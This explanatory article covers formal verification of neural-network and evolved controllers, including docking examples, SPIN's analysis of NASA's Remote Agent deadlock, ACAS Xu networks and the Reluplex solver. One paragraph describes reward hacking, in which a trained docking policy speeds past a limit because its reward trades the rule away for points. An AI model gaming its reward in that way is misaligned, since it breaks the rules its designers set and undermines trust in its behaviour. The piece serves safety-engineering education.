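# Formal Verification of Learned and Evolved Controllers in Spacecraft and Other Safety-Critical Systems

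## Why a trained or evolved controller is hard to verify

A controller, or policy, is the function that turns measurements of a system's state into commands. On a spacecraft, it might turn measurements of position and speed into thruster firings. Engineers have traditionally written such functions by hand. A learned controller, usually a neural network, instead gets its parameters from training. An evolved controller comes from a search that repeatedly varies candidate controllers and keeps those that score best.

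Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a stated property in every case the model allows. Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon use it on hardware or software (Wing, 2020, *Trustworthy AI*). Learned controllers are much harder to verify. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by engineers at the Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit space research organisation, describes a "trust gap" in which operators will not fly these controllers without more testing, and the controllers get little testing because operators will not fly them. A proof would be one way to close this gap, since it needs no flight.

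### A craft, a dock and six metres

In a simple example, a 12 kg spacecraft approaches a dock in a straight line, with a thruster that can brake with at most 1 newton of force. Its state consists of its distance d to the dock and its closing speed v. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses a spacecraft with the same mass and thrust, but that spacecraft moves in a plane and follows the equations of relative orbital motion.

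A force of one newton decelerates the 12 kg craft at 0.083 m/s². From 1 m/s, the craft takes 12 seconds and 6 metres to stop, and from v m/s it needs 6v² metres. If it is 5 metres from the dock and approaching at 1 m/s, it will hit the dock at about 0.4 m/s even if it brakes fully from that moment. No controller can prevent this, so the state is unsafe before any collision occurs.

So a state's safety depends on what can still happen from it, and a command's safety depends on the state it leads to. The lost states here are exactly those with d less than 6v². The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls such a set a backward reachable set. To find it, one works backwards in time from the bad outcome and collects the states from which safety is no longer certain.

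Controller and craft together form a closed loop. Once a second, say, the controller reads the state and outputs a thrust; the craft moves; the new state is the controller's next input. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write the loop as two lines, with N for the network and P for the "plant", the control engineer's word for the thing under control:

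u_k = N(x_{k−1})
x_k = P(x_{k−1}, u_k)

Here x is the state, u the command and k counts the steps. A small error in one command shifts every state that follows.

People want two kinds of guarantee about such a loop. A safety property states that the system never reaches a bad state, such as touching the dock while still moving forward. A liveness property states that it eventually reaches a good state, such as being docked. A single finite run can refute a safety property by reaching the bad state. Refuting a liveness property takes an infinite run that never reaches the good state, so no test can do it. In practice, a controller can also do well on one property and badly on the other. Among the networks that Mandal and colleagues trained for their docking task, the smallest, with four units in each of two layers, obeyed the speed limit in 100% of simulated runs but docked in only 10% of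 them.

### What a proof is a proof of

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, say a verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to be verified. Wing combines the same three elements in the formula E, M ⊨ P, which means "in environment E, model M satisfies property P". Including E makes the assumptions about the environment explicit.

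A hand-written braking rule provides an example of successful verification. Once a second, the craft coasts if d − v is at least 6v² and otherwise brakes at full thrust. The claim to verify is that a craft starting with d at least 6v² never touches the dock while moving forward.

Coasting for a second uses up v metres and leaves the speed alone, so the test itself guarantees that d is still at least 6v² a second later. Braking for a second shortens the remaining distance by v − 1/24 metres, and it shortens the stopping distance by exactly the same amount, so the inequality survives that too. If the craft comes to rest partway through the second, it has stopped in time and starts to back away. Those are all the cases. An inequality that survives every step in this way goes by the name of an invariant, and here it covers every starting state and every length of flight in a few lines of school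 algebra. (The rule is safe and nothing more. A craft that starts at rest will stay at rest for ever.)

The proof depends heavily on the environment model, which assumes a mass of 12 kg, a thruster that delivers its full 1 newton immediately, perfect measurements, and a start outside the lost region. If the real thruster gives only 0.9 newtons, the craft needs 6.7 metres to stop from 1 m/s. The rule starts braking at 6 metres, so the craft hits the dock at about 0.3 m/s. The proof is still correct for the modelled craft, but it doesn't cover the real one.

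### The same job done by a network

A small neural network can replace the rule, taking in d and v and outputting a thrust. In this example, it has two hidden layers of 20 units each, the size Mandal and colleagues settled on for their own controller. Each unit is a ReLU, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The whole controller consists of 501 numbers.

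The numbers in a trained control network are all known. Hobbs and colleagues note that such a network is typically frozen and deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. The probabilistic character of machine-learned models, which Wing stresses as a source of difficulty, therefore matters less here. Anyone could compute the thrust for a given state by hand in an afternoon.

The table has no structure that corresponds to the requirement. In the hand-written rule, a reviewer can trace "6v²" back to the mass and the thrust, but none of the table's 501 numbers represents a stopping distance. Each number affects the output across a large part of the state space, in combination with all the others, and a second training run from another random start would produce a different table. Wing roughly describes such a network as a tangle of if-then-else statements that a human would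 be unlikely to write. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call manual reasoning about large networks impossible. An evolved controller can be easier to read, since the search may return a formula short enough to print on one line. But the search keeps a formula because it scores well, so even a readable one comes without a reason for its constants.

When a network has no structure that a proof can use, the proof has to go case by case. Each ReLU unit is either active or inactive, and once the state of every unit is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But n units have up to 2^n combinations of states, so each added unit can double the work. Forty units have up to about 1.1 trillion combinations.

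That figure is a worst case, and it is far too high for the toy problem. With only two inputs, each unit in the first layer splits the plane along a line, and 20 lines cut a plane into at most 211 pieces. The second layer can cut each of those into at most 211 pieces, so there are at most 44,521 cases, which a laptop could enumerate. With four inputs, as in planar docking, the same reasoning gives about 38 million. The reduction from the worst case shrinks as the number of inputs and layers grows, and typical control networks trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in simulation to maximise a numerical reward) have two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 units each, according to Hobbs and colleagues, for a total of 64 to about 3,000 ReLUs.

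Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case. They also found that their solver, a program that decides whether a set of constraints can be satisfied, could often avoid the worst case by splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary, since many units never needed splitting.

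### Many decisions in a row

All of that concerns a single pass through the network, which produces one command from one state, whereas safety and liveness concern the whole docking approach. In the simulations by Mandal and colleagues, every network took at least 50 steps on average to dock. The obvious way to verify 50 steps is to chain 50 copies of the network together, each feeding the next through the equations of motion, and give the solver the whole chain. For the small network above, that means 2,000 ReLUs instead of 40. Mandal and colleagues judged that even the best current network verifiers were unlikely to manage it.

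Reachability analysis avoids the copies. It propagates a whole set of states one step at a time and, at each step, keeps a simple shape guaranteed to contain every state the closed loop can reach. If the shape never touches the bad region, the system is safe. But the shape also includes states the system never reaches, so it can touch the bad region even when the system is safe.

Suppose a spacecraft's closing speed is between 0.10 and 0.14 m/s, and the controller halves it each second. After one second, the true speed is between 0.05 and 0.07 m/s. A calculation that treats the speed and the reduction (0.05 to 0.07 m/s) as separate ranges loses the fact that a faster craft gets a larger reduction. It must allow for the lowest speed with the largest reduction and the highest speed with the smallest, so it gives a range of 0.03 to 0.09 m/s. The width of the computed range grows by half each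 second while that of the true range halves, so after two seconds the true range is 0.025 to 0.035 m/s and the computed range is −0.015 to 0.075 m/s, which includes a craft backing away from the dock.

Manganaris and colleagues trace how successive tools replaced simple ranges, or boxes, with polynomial approximations and other representations because errors from the network analysis and the motion analysis compounded each other. These representations do not eliminate the problem. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) reports that reachability analysis ultimately yielded no formal guarantee for the planar docking task.

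Such a failure does not show whether the controller was unsafe or the method too coarse. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. The range calculation above is sound because the real speed always lies inside the computed range, but it is incomplete because it can raise an alarm about a safe controller. Soundness is what matters for a safety case, because an unsound verifier can approve a controller that crashes, whereas an incomplete one wastes effort.

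Schilling and Zimmermann proved that no algorithm can decide, for every closed loop with a neural network controller, whether the loop will ever reach a given target state. They built a ReLU network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers that steps through any program for a simple abstract computer with two counters, one instruction per pass. The plant only returns the network's command as the next state. The loop reaches the target state exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can determine whether every program halts. For some plants, including ones that switch between a few linear rules, they show that a search over longer and longer runs will find a violation if one exists, but may never stop if none does.

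The theorem has limited bearing on a docking craft, because its construction needs exact arithmetic and counters that can grow without limit, and the craft has neither. It rules out a universal method, but not a proof about one particular controller. Such a proof needs something to replace the braking rule's invariant. One candidate is a certificate, a second function of the state whose checked conditions imply safety, liveness or both without following the loop step by step. Hobbs and colleagues still describe formal methods for neural networks as limited to small state spaces and short time horizons. Certificates ease the limit on time horizons more than the limit on state spaces.

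### Requirements, rewards and simulators

A proof also needs a formal statement of what is to be proved. "Never touch the dock while moving forward" is easy to write in symbols, and Mandal and colleagues say they chose docking partly because it has natural safety and liveness properties. Other requirements are harder to formalise. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. The network has to be trained because there is no formula for what a human looks like in a camera image. They advise specifying the whole vehicle instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object. That requirement is easier to state, but the proof becomes larger because it must also cover the camera, the road and everyone on it. Wing concludes that verification will be limited to what can be formalised.

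A learned controller's reward can't serve as its specification, because good performance on one objective can make up for breaking a rule. Suppose the reward is 100 points for docking, minus one point for every second above the speed limit. A run that speeds for 20 seconds and docks scores 80, while a cautious run that times out just short of the dock scores zero. Training will favour the speeding, even though the designer meant the limit as a rule. Researchers use the term reward hacking for policies that collect a high reward in ways their designers did not intend. Seshia and colleagues trace the underlying mismatch to how objectives are written, since a system either meets or fails an objective stated in logic, while machine learning uses penalties and rewards that can be traded off. The fitness score in an evolutionary search has the same problem, because selection acts on the score and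 a rare collision may barely lower an average over many runs.

Training by trial and error takes thousands to millions of simulated runs, so designers keep the simulator fast by leaving details out of the spacecraft model. Hobbs and colleagues list unmodelled dynamics, sensor noise and actuator limits as the usual reasons a policy that works in simulation fails outside it. This simulation-to-reality gap affects proofs as well as training, because a proof that uses the simulator's equations leaves out the same details.

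Engineers can widen the environment model until it surely contains reality, but the wider model may rule out safe behavior. If the model lets the thruster deliver anything from 0.9 to 1 newton, the proof covers the weak thruster from before but excludes some approaches that a healthy craft could fly. If the model also lets the thruster fail completely, no approach is safe at any speed. Seshia and colleagues expect the same problem on a larger scale for a car in city traffic, where a model broad enough to include everything other drivers might do would produce an overwhelming number of spurious violations.

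The controller in the proof may differ from the controller on board. Proofs normally treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, but flight computers round, and with rounding the order of additions can change a sum. Szász and colleagues argue that a sound proof about the mathematical network therefore need not hold for the deployed one. Rounding will rarely matter for a craft with a safety margin of centimetres, but a proof is supposed to cover the rare cases too.

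### Four thousand clean runs

The alternative to proof is testing, which Mandal and colleagues tried first. They trained networks of seven sizes and ran each through 4,000 simulated approaches, checking whether the craft docked and whether it kept to a speed limit that drops near the dock.

| Units per hidden layer | Runs within the speed limit (%) | Runs that docked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 100 | 10 |
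| 8, 8 | 11 | 100 |
| 16, 16 | 30 | 100 |
| 32, 32 | 5 | 100 |
| 64, 64 | 100 | 100 |
| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 100 | 99 |
| 200, 200 | 92 | 100 |

Testing revealed that the 32-32 network always docked but almost always broke the speed limit on the way. It also showed that safety does not improve steadily with network size, so success with one network is little evidence that the next will be safe.

But the 64-64 network's two perfect scores do not rule out rare failures. Assuming 100% means 4,000 out of 4,000, a network with a true failure rate of p would have a (1 − p)^4000 chance of passing every run, if the runs are independent. That chance stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.075%, so at the usual 95% confidence the test cannot exclude a failure in every 1,300 or so approaches. This upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs, so lowering it to one in a million would take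 about three million clean runs.

Simulated runs take little compute, and three million is a reasonable number for a model this simple. The limit that is harder to overcome is that the bound applies only to the conditions sampled. Each of the 4,000 runs began with the craft at rest, within 10 metres of the dock along each axis. The runs provide no statistical information about a craft that arrives drifting at 0.3 m/s after a bad burn, because it belongs to a different population.

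Falsification, a more aggressive form of testing described by Manganaris and colleagues, uses optimisation to search for a starting state that leads to a violation. It often finds bugs that random sampling would miss, but failing to find one does not prove that the controller is safe. In the terms defined above, approving a controller whenever the search finds no violation is complete, because it approves every safe controller, but unsound, because it also approves some unsafe ones.

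### Before flight, during flight, or by design

A proof before deployment covers the controller as built. For the docking network, it would show that the craft keeps d at least 6v² from every permitted start. Checking during operation is less demanding. A runtime monitor measures d and v each second and reports when the margin gets small, and run time assurance also replaces any command that would leave too little room to stop. Correct-by-construction design derives the controller from the requirement, or builds the requirement into training, so that the finished controller should already meet it. Seshia and colleagues present this as the ideal, but note that nobody yet has the theory for systems that combine learned and conventional parts.

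In the docking example, checking during operation seems to provide a lot of assurance for little work. The hand-written braking rule can take over from the network whenever the rule's test fails, so the safety argument rests on one inequality, regardless of the network's 501 numbers. That argument still depends on the thruster delivering its one newton, and it doesn't show that the craft will ever dock.

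## Remote Agent: model checking hand-written spacecraft autonomy

The braking rule was easy to verify because it was short and a reader could follow the reason for it. Remote Agent, which controlled parts of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999, was thousands of lines long, but people had written those lines and could explain what each was for. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) lists it first in a table of spacecraft that have flown with artificial intelligence on board, and describes its methods as symbolic reasoning and planning. It had no trained parts, and Douglas Bernard of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) said it could not learn, according to the trade journalist McHale.

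Operators normally send a spacecraft a timed list of commands. Remote Agent instead took goals, such as thrusting with the ion engine for at most 12 hours, and worked out the commands on board. A planner turned the goals into a schedule of tasks, an executive carried out the tasks, and a diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to detect faults. The executive ran several tasks at once by switching the processor between them, and the timing of the switches could vary between runs. This switching caused most of the errors described below.

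### How SPIN searches

Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of a model for violations of a property. SPIN, designed by Gerard Holzmann of Bell Labs, is a model checker for programs with several tasks running at once. *Using SPIN Model Checking for Flight Software Verification* (Glück and Holzmann, 2002) explains how it works. A state consists of the point each task has reached in its program, the value of every variable, and the contents of every message queue. From the initial state, SPIN works out which tasks could take the next step, tries each one, and continues from the resulting states. When it reaches a state it has already visited, it goes back to a choice it has not yet tried. Every variable has a finite range, so the search must end, given enough time and memory. SPIN prints the steps that led to any violation it finds. If the search finishes without finding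 one, the property holds in every run of the model.

Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 different orders, and three such tasks in about 5.6 trillion. Many of those orders pass through the same states, so SPIN searches states rather than orders. Three ten-step tasks have only 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 combinations of positions, but each variable can multiply that number, and two eight-bit counters would raise it to as many as 87 million. This growth, known as state explosion, is the main practical limit on model checking. SPIN limits it partly by identifying steps whose order makes no difference to the property being checked and trying only one order.

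In *Flight Guidance System Validation Using SPIN*, Naydich and Nowakowski (1998) applied SPIN to the logic that switches an aircraft's flight guidance system between modes. The state space was too large to search exhaustively, so they used a partial search, which can find errors but can't rule them out.

The model must also include everything that can affect the program from outside. Glück and Holzmann give the example of a telephone exchange. Nobody can predict what subscribers will do, so the model contains a process that lifts the receiver, dials and hangs up at random. It can even lift the receiver twice in a row, which no real subscriber can do. If the exchange works correctly with this process, it also does with any real subscriber.

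### From 3,000 lines to 500

In April and May 1997, while Remote Agent was still in development, Klaus Havelund, Michael Lowry and John Penix of NASA's Ames Research Center applied SPIN to the core of the executive. They described the work in a journal paper, *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (2001). *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, covers both this analysis and a second one done after the flight.

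Tasks in the executive often needed a condition to hold while they ran. One task might need the camera on while another tried to turn it off, so a task first had to lock the condition in a shared table. A separate database recorded the spacecraft's true state. If the camera switched off unexpectedly while a task had it locked on, the table and the database would no longer match, and the task had to stop. A background task called the daemon woke whenever the table or the database changed, checked for mismatches, and went back to sleep.

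The executive's core was about 3,000 lines of LISP code. The team translated it by hand into a 500-line model that kept the operations on the lock table, left out most other details, and allowed only a few tasks and conditions. The translation took about 12 person-weeks, and the checking took about a week. Most of that week was not computing time, since a typical search covered 3,000 to 200,000 states in at most 20 seconds.

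Nobody proved that the smaller model kept all the errors of the original, and Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost some. If SPIN had found no errors, that would therefore have been weak evidence that the LISP program had none. The errors SPIN did find were much stronger evidence of faults in the program, because the team confirmed that each was also in the LISP code.

They checked two properties. The first, a safety property, was that a task releases all its locks before it ends. The second, a liveness property, was that if a locked condition fails, every task relying on it eventually stops. Testing can't refute the second property, but SPIN can, by finding a cycle that the program could repeat forever without the task stopping. This works because SPIN's model is finite, so an infinite run must eventually revisit a state.

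The search led to the discovery of five errors. One violated the first property, three violated the second, and the fifth only made the program run some code twice. The paper's abstract and a co-author's slides, Pecheur's *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*, describe all five as concurrency errors, but the detailed account describes only four that way. Remote Agent's programmers said they would probably not have found the errors otherwise, and that the work had exposed a major design flaw.

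The error in releasing locks arose because the programmers had protected a task against interruption everywhere except in the code that released its locks. If a condition failed at that point, the daemon could interrupt the task before the lock was released, and the task would end with the lock still in place.

### A lost wake-up

One of the daemon's errors matters most for what happened later. The daemon slept until an event woke it, so an event that arrived while it was awake could go unnoticed. To prevent this, the programmers made each event increment a counter. Before going to sleep, the daemon compared the counter with the total it had stored earlier and checked the table again if the two differed.

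Suppose that both numbers stand at 7. SPIN found a run of the following kind:

| Step | Daemon | Process that reports changes on board | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares the lock table with the database and finds no disagreement | | 7 |
| 2 | Compares the counter with its stored total of 7 and finds no change, so its next step is to sleep | | 7 |
| 3 | | Records that the camera has switched off, raises the counter and sends a wake-up signal | 8 |
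| 4 | Goes to sleep | | 8 |

The signal in step 3 has no effect because the daemon is still awake. In step 4 the daemon goes to sleep because of an outdated comparison. The task that needs the camera continues without it unless a later event wakes the daemon.

Almost any other timing would have been harmless. If the camera had switched off before step 2, the counters would have differed and the daemon would have checked again, and if it had switched off after step 4, the signal would have woken the daemon. The team suggested putting the comparison and the sleep inside a critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler cannot interrupt.

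### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May 1999. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that about 20 hours later, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not ordered the ion engine to stop thrusting as planned. The spacecraft was healthy, but the executive was stuck. The team gathered what data it could and stopped the experiment, with about 70% of its objectives complete. By late afternoon, the team had traced the problem to a missing critical section.

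Two tasks in the executive were exchanging events. The first compared a counter with its stored value and slept if nothing had changed. When it woke, it sent an event to the second, which needed that event before it could send another one back. In flight, an event arrived after the first task had made its comparison but before it went to sleep. The first task missed the event and slept, while the second waited for a reply, leaving them deadlocked. A later event might have woken the daemon, but here the only task that could trigger one was asleep.

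Havelund and colleagues describe this error as isomorphic to the one SPIN had found in the daemon two years earlier. The 1997 analysis missed it because programmers wrote the faulty code after that work ended. The analysis was also a trial of the technology, and the team had not been asked to model the whole executive and lacked the resources to do so.

Testing also missed the deadlock, which never appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level tests on JPL's flight testbed. Nayak and colleagues say that the two tasks had raced thousands of times on the ground without deadlocking. Under the rule of thumb from the docking tests, 3,000 races without a deadlock, for example, would put the chance of one below about 0.1% per race. But that bound holds only if the timing in flight resembles the timing on the ground, and Havelund and colleagues point out that scheduling is very sensitive to the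 operating environment.

*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives another reason. The testers had concentrated on the descriptions of the spacecraft that Remote Agent reasoned with, and tested its general-purpose reasoning engines only as a side effect. The paper recommends formal methods for the engines, since many missions could reuse them and share the cost.

The mission's managers chose not to send up a corrected version, because nobody had tested it enough and the deadlock seemed unlikely to recur. So on Friday Remote Agent ran again with a known bug, and it completed the remaining objectives. During this second run, a message about the ion engine got lost on its way to Remote Agent, leaving it with a wrong estimate of the engine's state. The problem turned out to be harmless, but a model of the executive would have covered it only if someone had included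 lost messages in it.

### Finding it again over a weekend

That same Friday, a group at Ames tested whether its tools could have caught the deadlock. The group had the executive's source code and knew only that the failure involved communication between the planner and executive processes. One team read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second team received those lines without being told where the suspected error was, and wrote a small model in Java. Java PathFinder translated the model for SPIN, which had found the deadlock by Sunday morning.

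This is good evidence that model checking can confirm such an error quickly, but weaker evidence that the group would have found it without the flight, because members of both teams noticed the resemblance to the 1997 bug while reading the code.

The event counter could grow without limit, which would make the state space infinite, so the second team made it count 0, 1, 2 and then start again at 0. Three events in a row then look like none, and nobody had proved that this was harmless. The group later built a tool that replaced the counters with yes-or-no variables, such as whether the task's stored value equals the current count. A new event turns a yes into a no, and where the tool can't determine the answer, the model includes both possibilities. The resulting model covers everything the real program can do and possibly more. A proof about the model therefore also applies to the program,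 although a reported error may be a false alarm. The user still has to choose suitable variables.

Glück and Holzmann extracted models directly from Deep Space 1's C code. For a module of about 5,000 lines that handled data for transmission to Earth, they wrote a 146-line file specifying which parts the extractor should keep. They also replaced the hardware with small routines that reported success or failure at random. Extraction removes most of the translation work and keeps the model up to date as the code changes, but a person still has to decide what to leave out.

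### What a network lacks

Havelund's group could recognise the flight error because a few readable lines of code resembled a few others, and the repair changed only a few lines. The code that runs a neural network is the same whether the network docks a spacecraft or steers a car, because everything specific to the task is in the weights. A solver can find an input that makes the network do something unsafe, but it can't identify a faulty line to fix. The usual repair is more training, which may change every weight, so that earlier proofs no longer apply to the network.

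The state space is also far too large. In the docking example, distance and speed stored as 32-bit numbers have about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations. At 10,000 states a second, roughly the pace of the 1997 searches if the largest was also the slowest, SPIN would need about 58 million years to visit them all. A computer a million times faster would still need 58 years. Dividing distances and speeds into a coarse grid gives a smaller model, but each cell then contains many states for which the network may choose different commands, and a sound model has to allow for all of them. (Some shields do use finite models of this kind, as does probabilistic model checking, which calculates the chance of a violation.)

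The team could leave most of the LISP code out of their model of the executive because they could see that it did not affect the lock table. A person also cannot simplify a network this way, because reading its weights does not show which ones can be left out. The simplification has to be calculated, for example by computing a range that contains every value a unit can output.

### Checking the code around the network

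A spacecraft with a learned controller still needs ordinary software. A scheduler allocates processor time to tasks, mode logic determines when the network has control, and a runtime monitor may switch control to a backup. These components are usually hand-written and mostly discrete, so model checking still suits them. *Analyzing FreeRTOS Scheduling Behaviors with the Spin Model Checker* (2022) applies it to the scheduler of an operating system for small computers. *A Spin-based model checking for the simple concurrent program* (2018) covers a similar system and checks for deadlocks, race conditions and tasks that never run. *Formal Specification and Quantitative Analysis of a Constellation of Navigation Satellites* (2014) lists space applications, from the Mars Polar Lander's descent to satellite control software. Dennis (2010), in *Agent Based Approaches to Engineering Autonomous Space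 Software*, had tools for the discrete parts of a satellite's decision-making, but left open how far they could extend to the continuous parts.

In a model of the docking craft, the network can be treated like the telephone subscriber, as a process that may output any thrust at any time. If SPIN then proves that the backup always takes over within one second of an alarm, that result holds for every network, including one retrained later, because the proof doesn't use the weights. It doesn't establish that the alarm comes early enough to stop the craft. That depends on the 6v² inequality and the thruster.

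The handover is still worth checking because it could contain the same error SPIN found in the daemon in 1997. A monitor could determine that the craft has enough room to stop, miss a new measurement just before going to sleep, and leave the network in control while the craft runs out of room.

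## Collision avoidance networks checked one decision at a time

SPIN can check the software around a network without any information about the network. Checking the network's commands requires a different kind of solver. A common test case for these solvers is a set of networks designed to steer uncrewed aircraft away from collisions.

### From a 2 GB table to 45 networks

ACAS X is a newer alternative to TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large commercial aircraft must carry, and ACAS Xu is its version for uncrewed aircraft. Katz and colleagues list seven inputs to ACAS Xu: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system scores five advisories ("clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong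 left or right turn at 3 degrees per second) and issues the one with the lowest score.

The original design looks up the advisory in a table of more than 2 GB, which may be too big for certified flight hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. The early prototype that Katz and colleagues studied has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Each has 13,305 parameters, so at four bytes per parameter all 45 networks take up about 2.4 MB, consistent with the "less than 3MB" that Katz and colleagues report.

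An engineer can check a table entry by entry, but a network also produces outputs for all the inputs between those entries, most of which nobody has checked. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues consider insufficient for a network. By the rule of thumb from the docking tests, 1.5 million encounters without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about one in 500,000.

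### Turning a requirement into a search

A property of a network has a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. For example, if the intruder is far away and much slower (precondition), the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a certain threshold (postcondition). The solver checks whether any input meets the precondition but violates the postcondition. If one exists, the query is satisfiable, and running the network on that input confirms the violation. If the solver proves that none exists, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds for every input that meets the precondition.

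For example, a solver checks the claim that the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) stays below 1.5 for x between −1 and 1 by looking for an x in that range where y is at least 1.5.

The simplest method is to calculate a range for each unit. Both units have inputs between −1 and 1, so both have outputs between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. That isn't good enough. The calculation allows both units to output 1 at the same time, which can't happen, because one needs x = 1 and the other x = −1. (The range calculation for the closing speed lost information in the same way.)

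Splitting on the sign of x fixes this. If x is at least 0, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, y = −x, which is also at most 1. The true maximum is therefore 1. Only the calculation with the split proves that y stays below 1.5.

### Reluplex

Reluplex, the solver Katz and colleagues built, avoids splitting where it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and limits. Simplex starts with a guess that breaks some of the limits, then repairs the violations one at a time until it finds a solution or shows that none exists. A ReLU isn't linear, so Reluplex represents each unit's input and output as separate variables, lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function, and repairs those violations too.

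Katz and colleagues demonstrate the method on the equations of the toy network above, asking whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1:

1. All variables start at 0, so y is too small. Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. Since y is the sum of the two units' outputs, Reluplex raises the first unit's output to 0.5.
3. That unit's input is still 0, which doesn't match its output, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5.
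4. The first unit's input has to equal x, so x becomes 0.5.
5. The second unit's input has to equal −x, so it becomes −0.5. The unit's output is 0, as it should be, and the search ends with x = 0.5 as an answer.

Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the limits on variables as it goes, which can make a split unnecessary. If y has to be at least 1.5 and neither unit can output more than 1, then both must output at least 0.5, so both are active. That would require x to be at least 0.5 and at most −0.5, which is impossible. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units often settled the rest.

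Katz and colleagues gave five general-purpose solvers eight simple queries about these networks, with a limit of four hours per query. None of the solvers answered more than three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

The researchers then tested ten properties that were more realistic, checking some of them on many networks, for a total of 171 queries. Reluplex solved 166 of these in about ten days of computing time and timed out on the other five. It proved the property about a distant, slower intruder for 41 networks, taking 2.7 hours on average, and timed out on the remaining four. It also proved one version of the property that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, for all 42 networks tested, in about 11 minutes each.

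One of the properties that failed required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slower. Of the 36 networks for which the solver reached an answer, 35 violated it. This behavior turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may get another turn advisory even when the intruder is far away. The mistake was in the property, and the solver could not have detected it.

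The solver took 11 hours to find a more useful violation. With a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", one network should have advised either "weak left" or "clear of conflict", but for some input it advised something else. Simulations had already shown that this network differed from the lookup table, and the plan was to retrain it. The solver therefore confirmed a known fault in this case, and the new information came from the proofs.

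### Logic puzzles made of ReLUs

A better algorithm is unlikely to make all such queries fast, because the problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues proved the NP-completeness by building 3-SAT logic puzzles out of ReLUs. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". Nobody knows a method that is fast for every such list, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

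If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) equals 1 when the clause "A or B or not C" is satisfied and 0 when it isn't. The results for n clauses add up to n exactly when all of them are satisfied. A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, but requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal 0 for each input x rules out everything except 0 and 1. A solver that could quickly answer every question about ReLU networks could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle.

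This result concerns the worst case, and there is no particular reason to expect a network trained to avoid aircraft to contain a hard logic puzzle. It also matters for trusting the answers, because a violation is easy to check by running the network, while a proof that there are none may be extremely long. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) found the same asymmetry in a related problem, proving in *Hyperlyve* that checking a type of stability certificate made of ReLUs is co-NP-complete, or among the hardest problems in which a "no" has short evidence but a "yes" may not.

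### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Most of the leading tools now use branch and bound. They first bound the output, and if that bound is too loose to prove the property, they split the problem into parts and bound each part. They also bound each unit's output between two linear functions of x, which gives tighter bounds than the fixed ranges above.

For an input z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. In the toy network, y is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2. The x terms cancel, and the bound is exactly 1, without any split.

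The lines can't prove every true claim. One example is y = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 0.5), again with x between −1 and 1. Its graph is a tent that peaks at 0.5 when x = 0.5. At that point the line above the first unit is at 0.75, and no line below the second unit can reduce the total, so the best upper bound is 0.75. The lines therefore can't prove that y stays below 0.6, although it does. After a split at x = 0, the first unit is exactly x on one side and 0 on the other, and the upper bounds on y become 0.5 and 0, which proves the claim.

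α,β-CROWN, a tool developed mainly at the University of Illinois, does this on a graphics processor (GPU). It adjusts the slopes of the lines to get the tightest bound and includes the split conditions in the calculation. Other tools split the ranges of the inputs instead of the units, which works well for networks like those of ACAS Xu that have only a few inputs. It gets harder as inputs are added. Yarbrough and colleagues say that branch and bound often becomes prohibitively expensive for complex systems with more dimensions.

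### What the tools could solve in 2026

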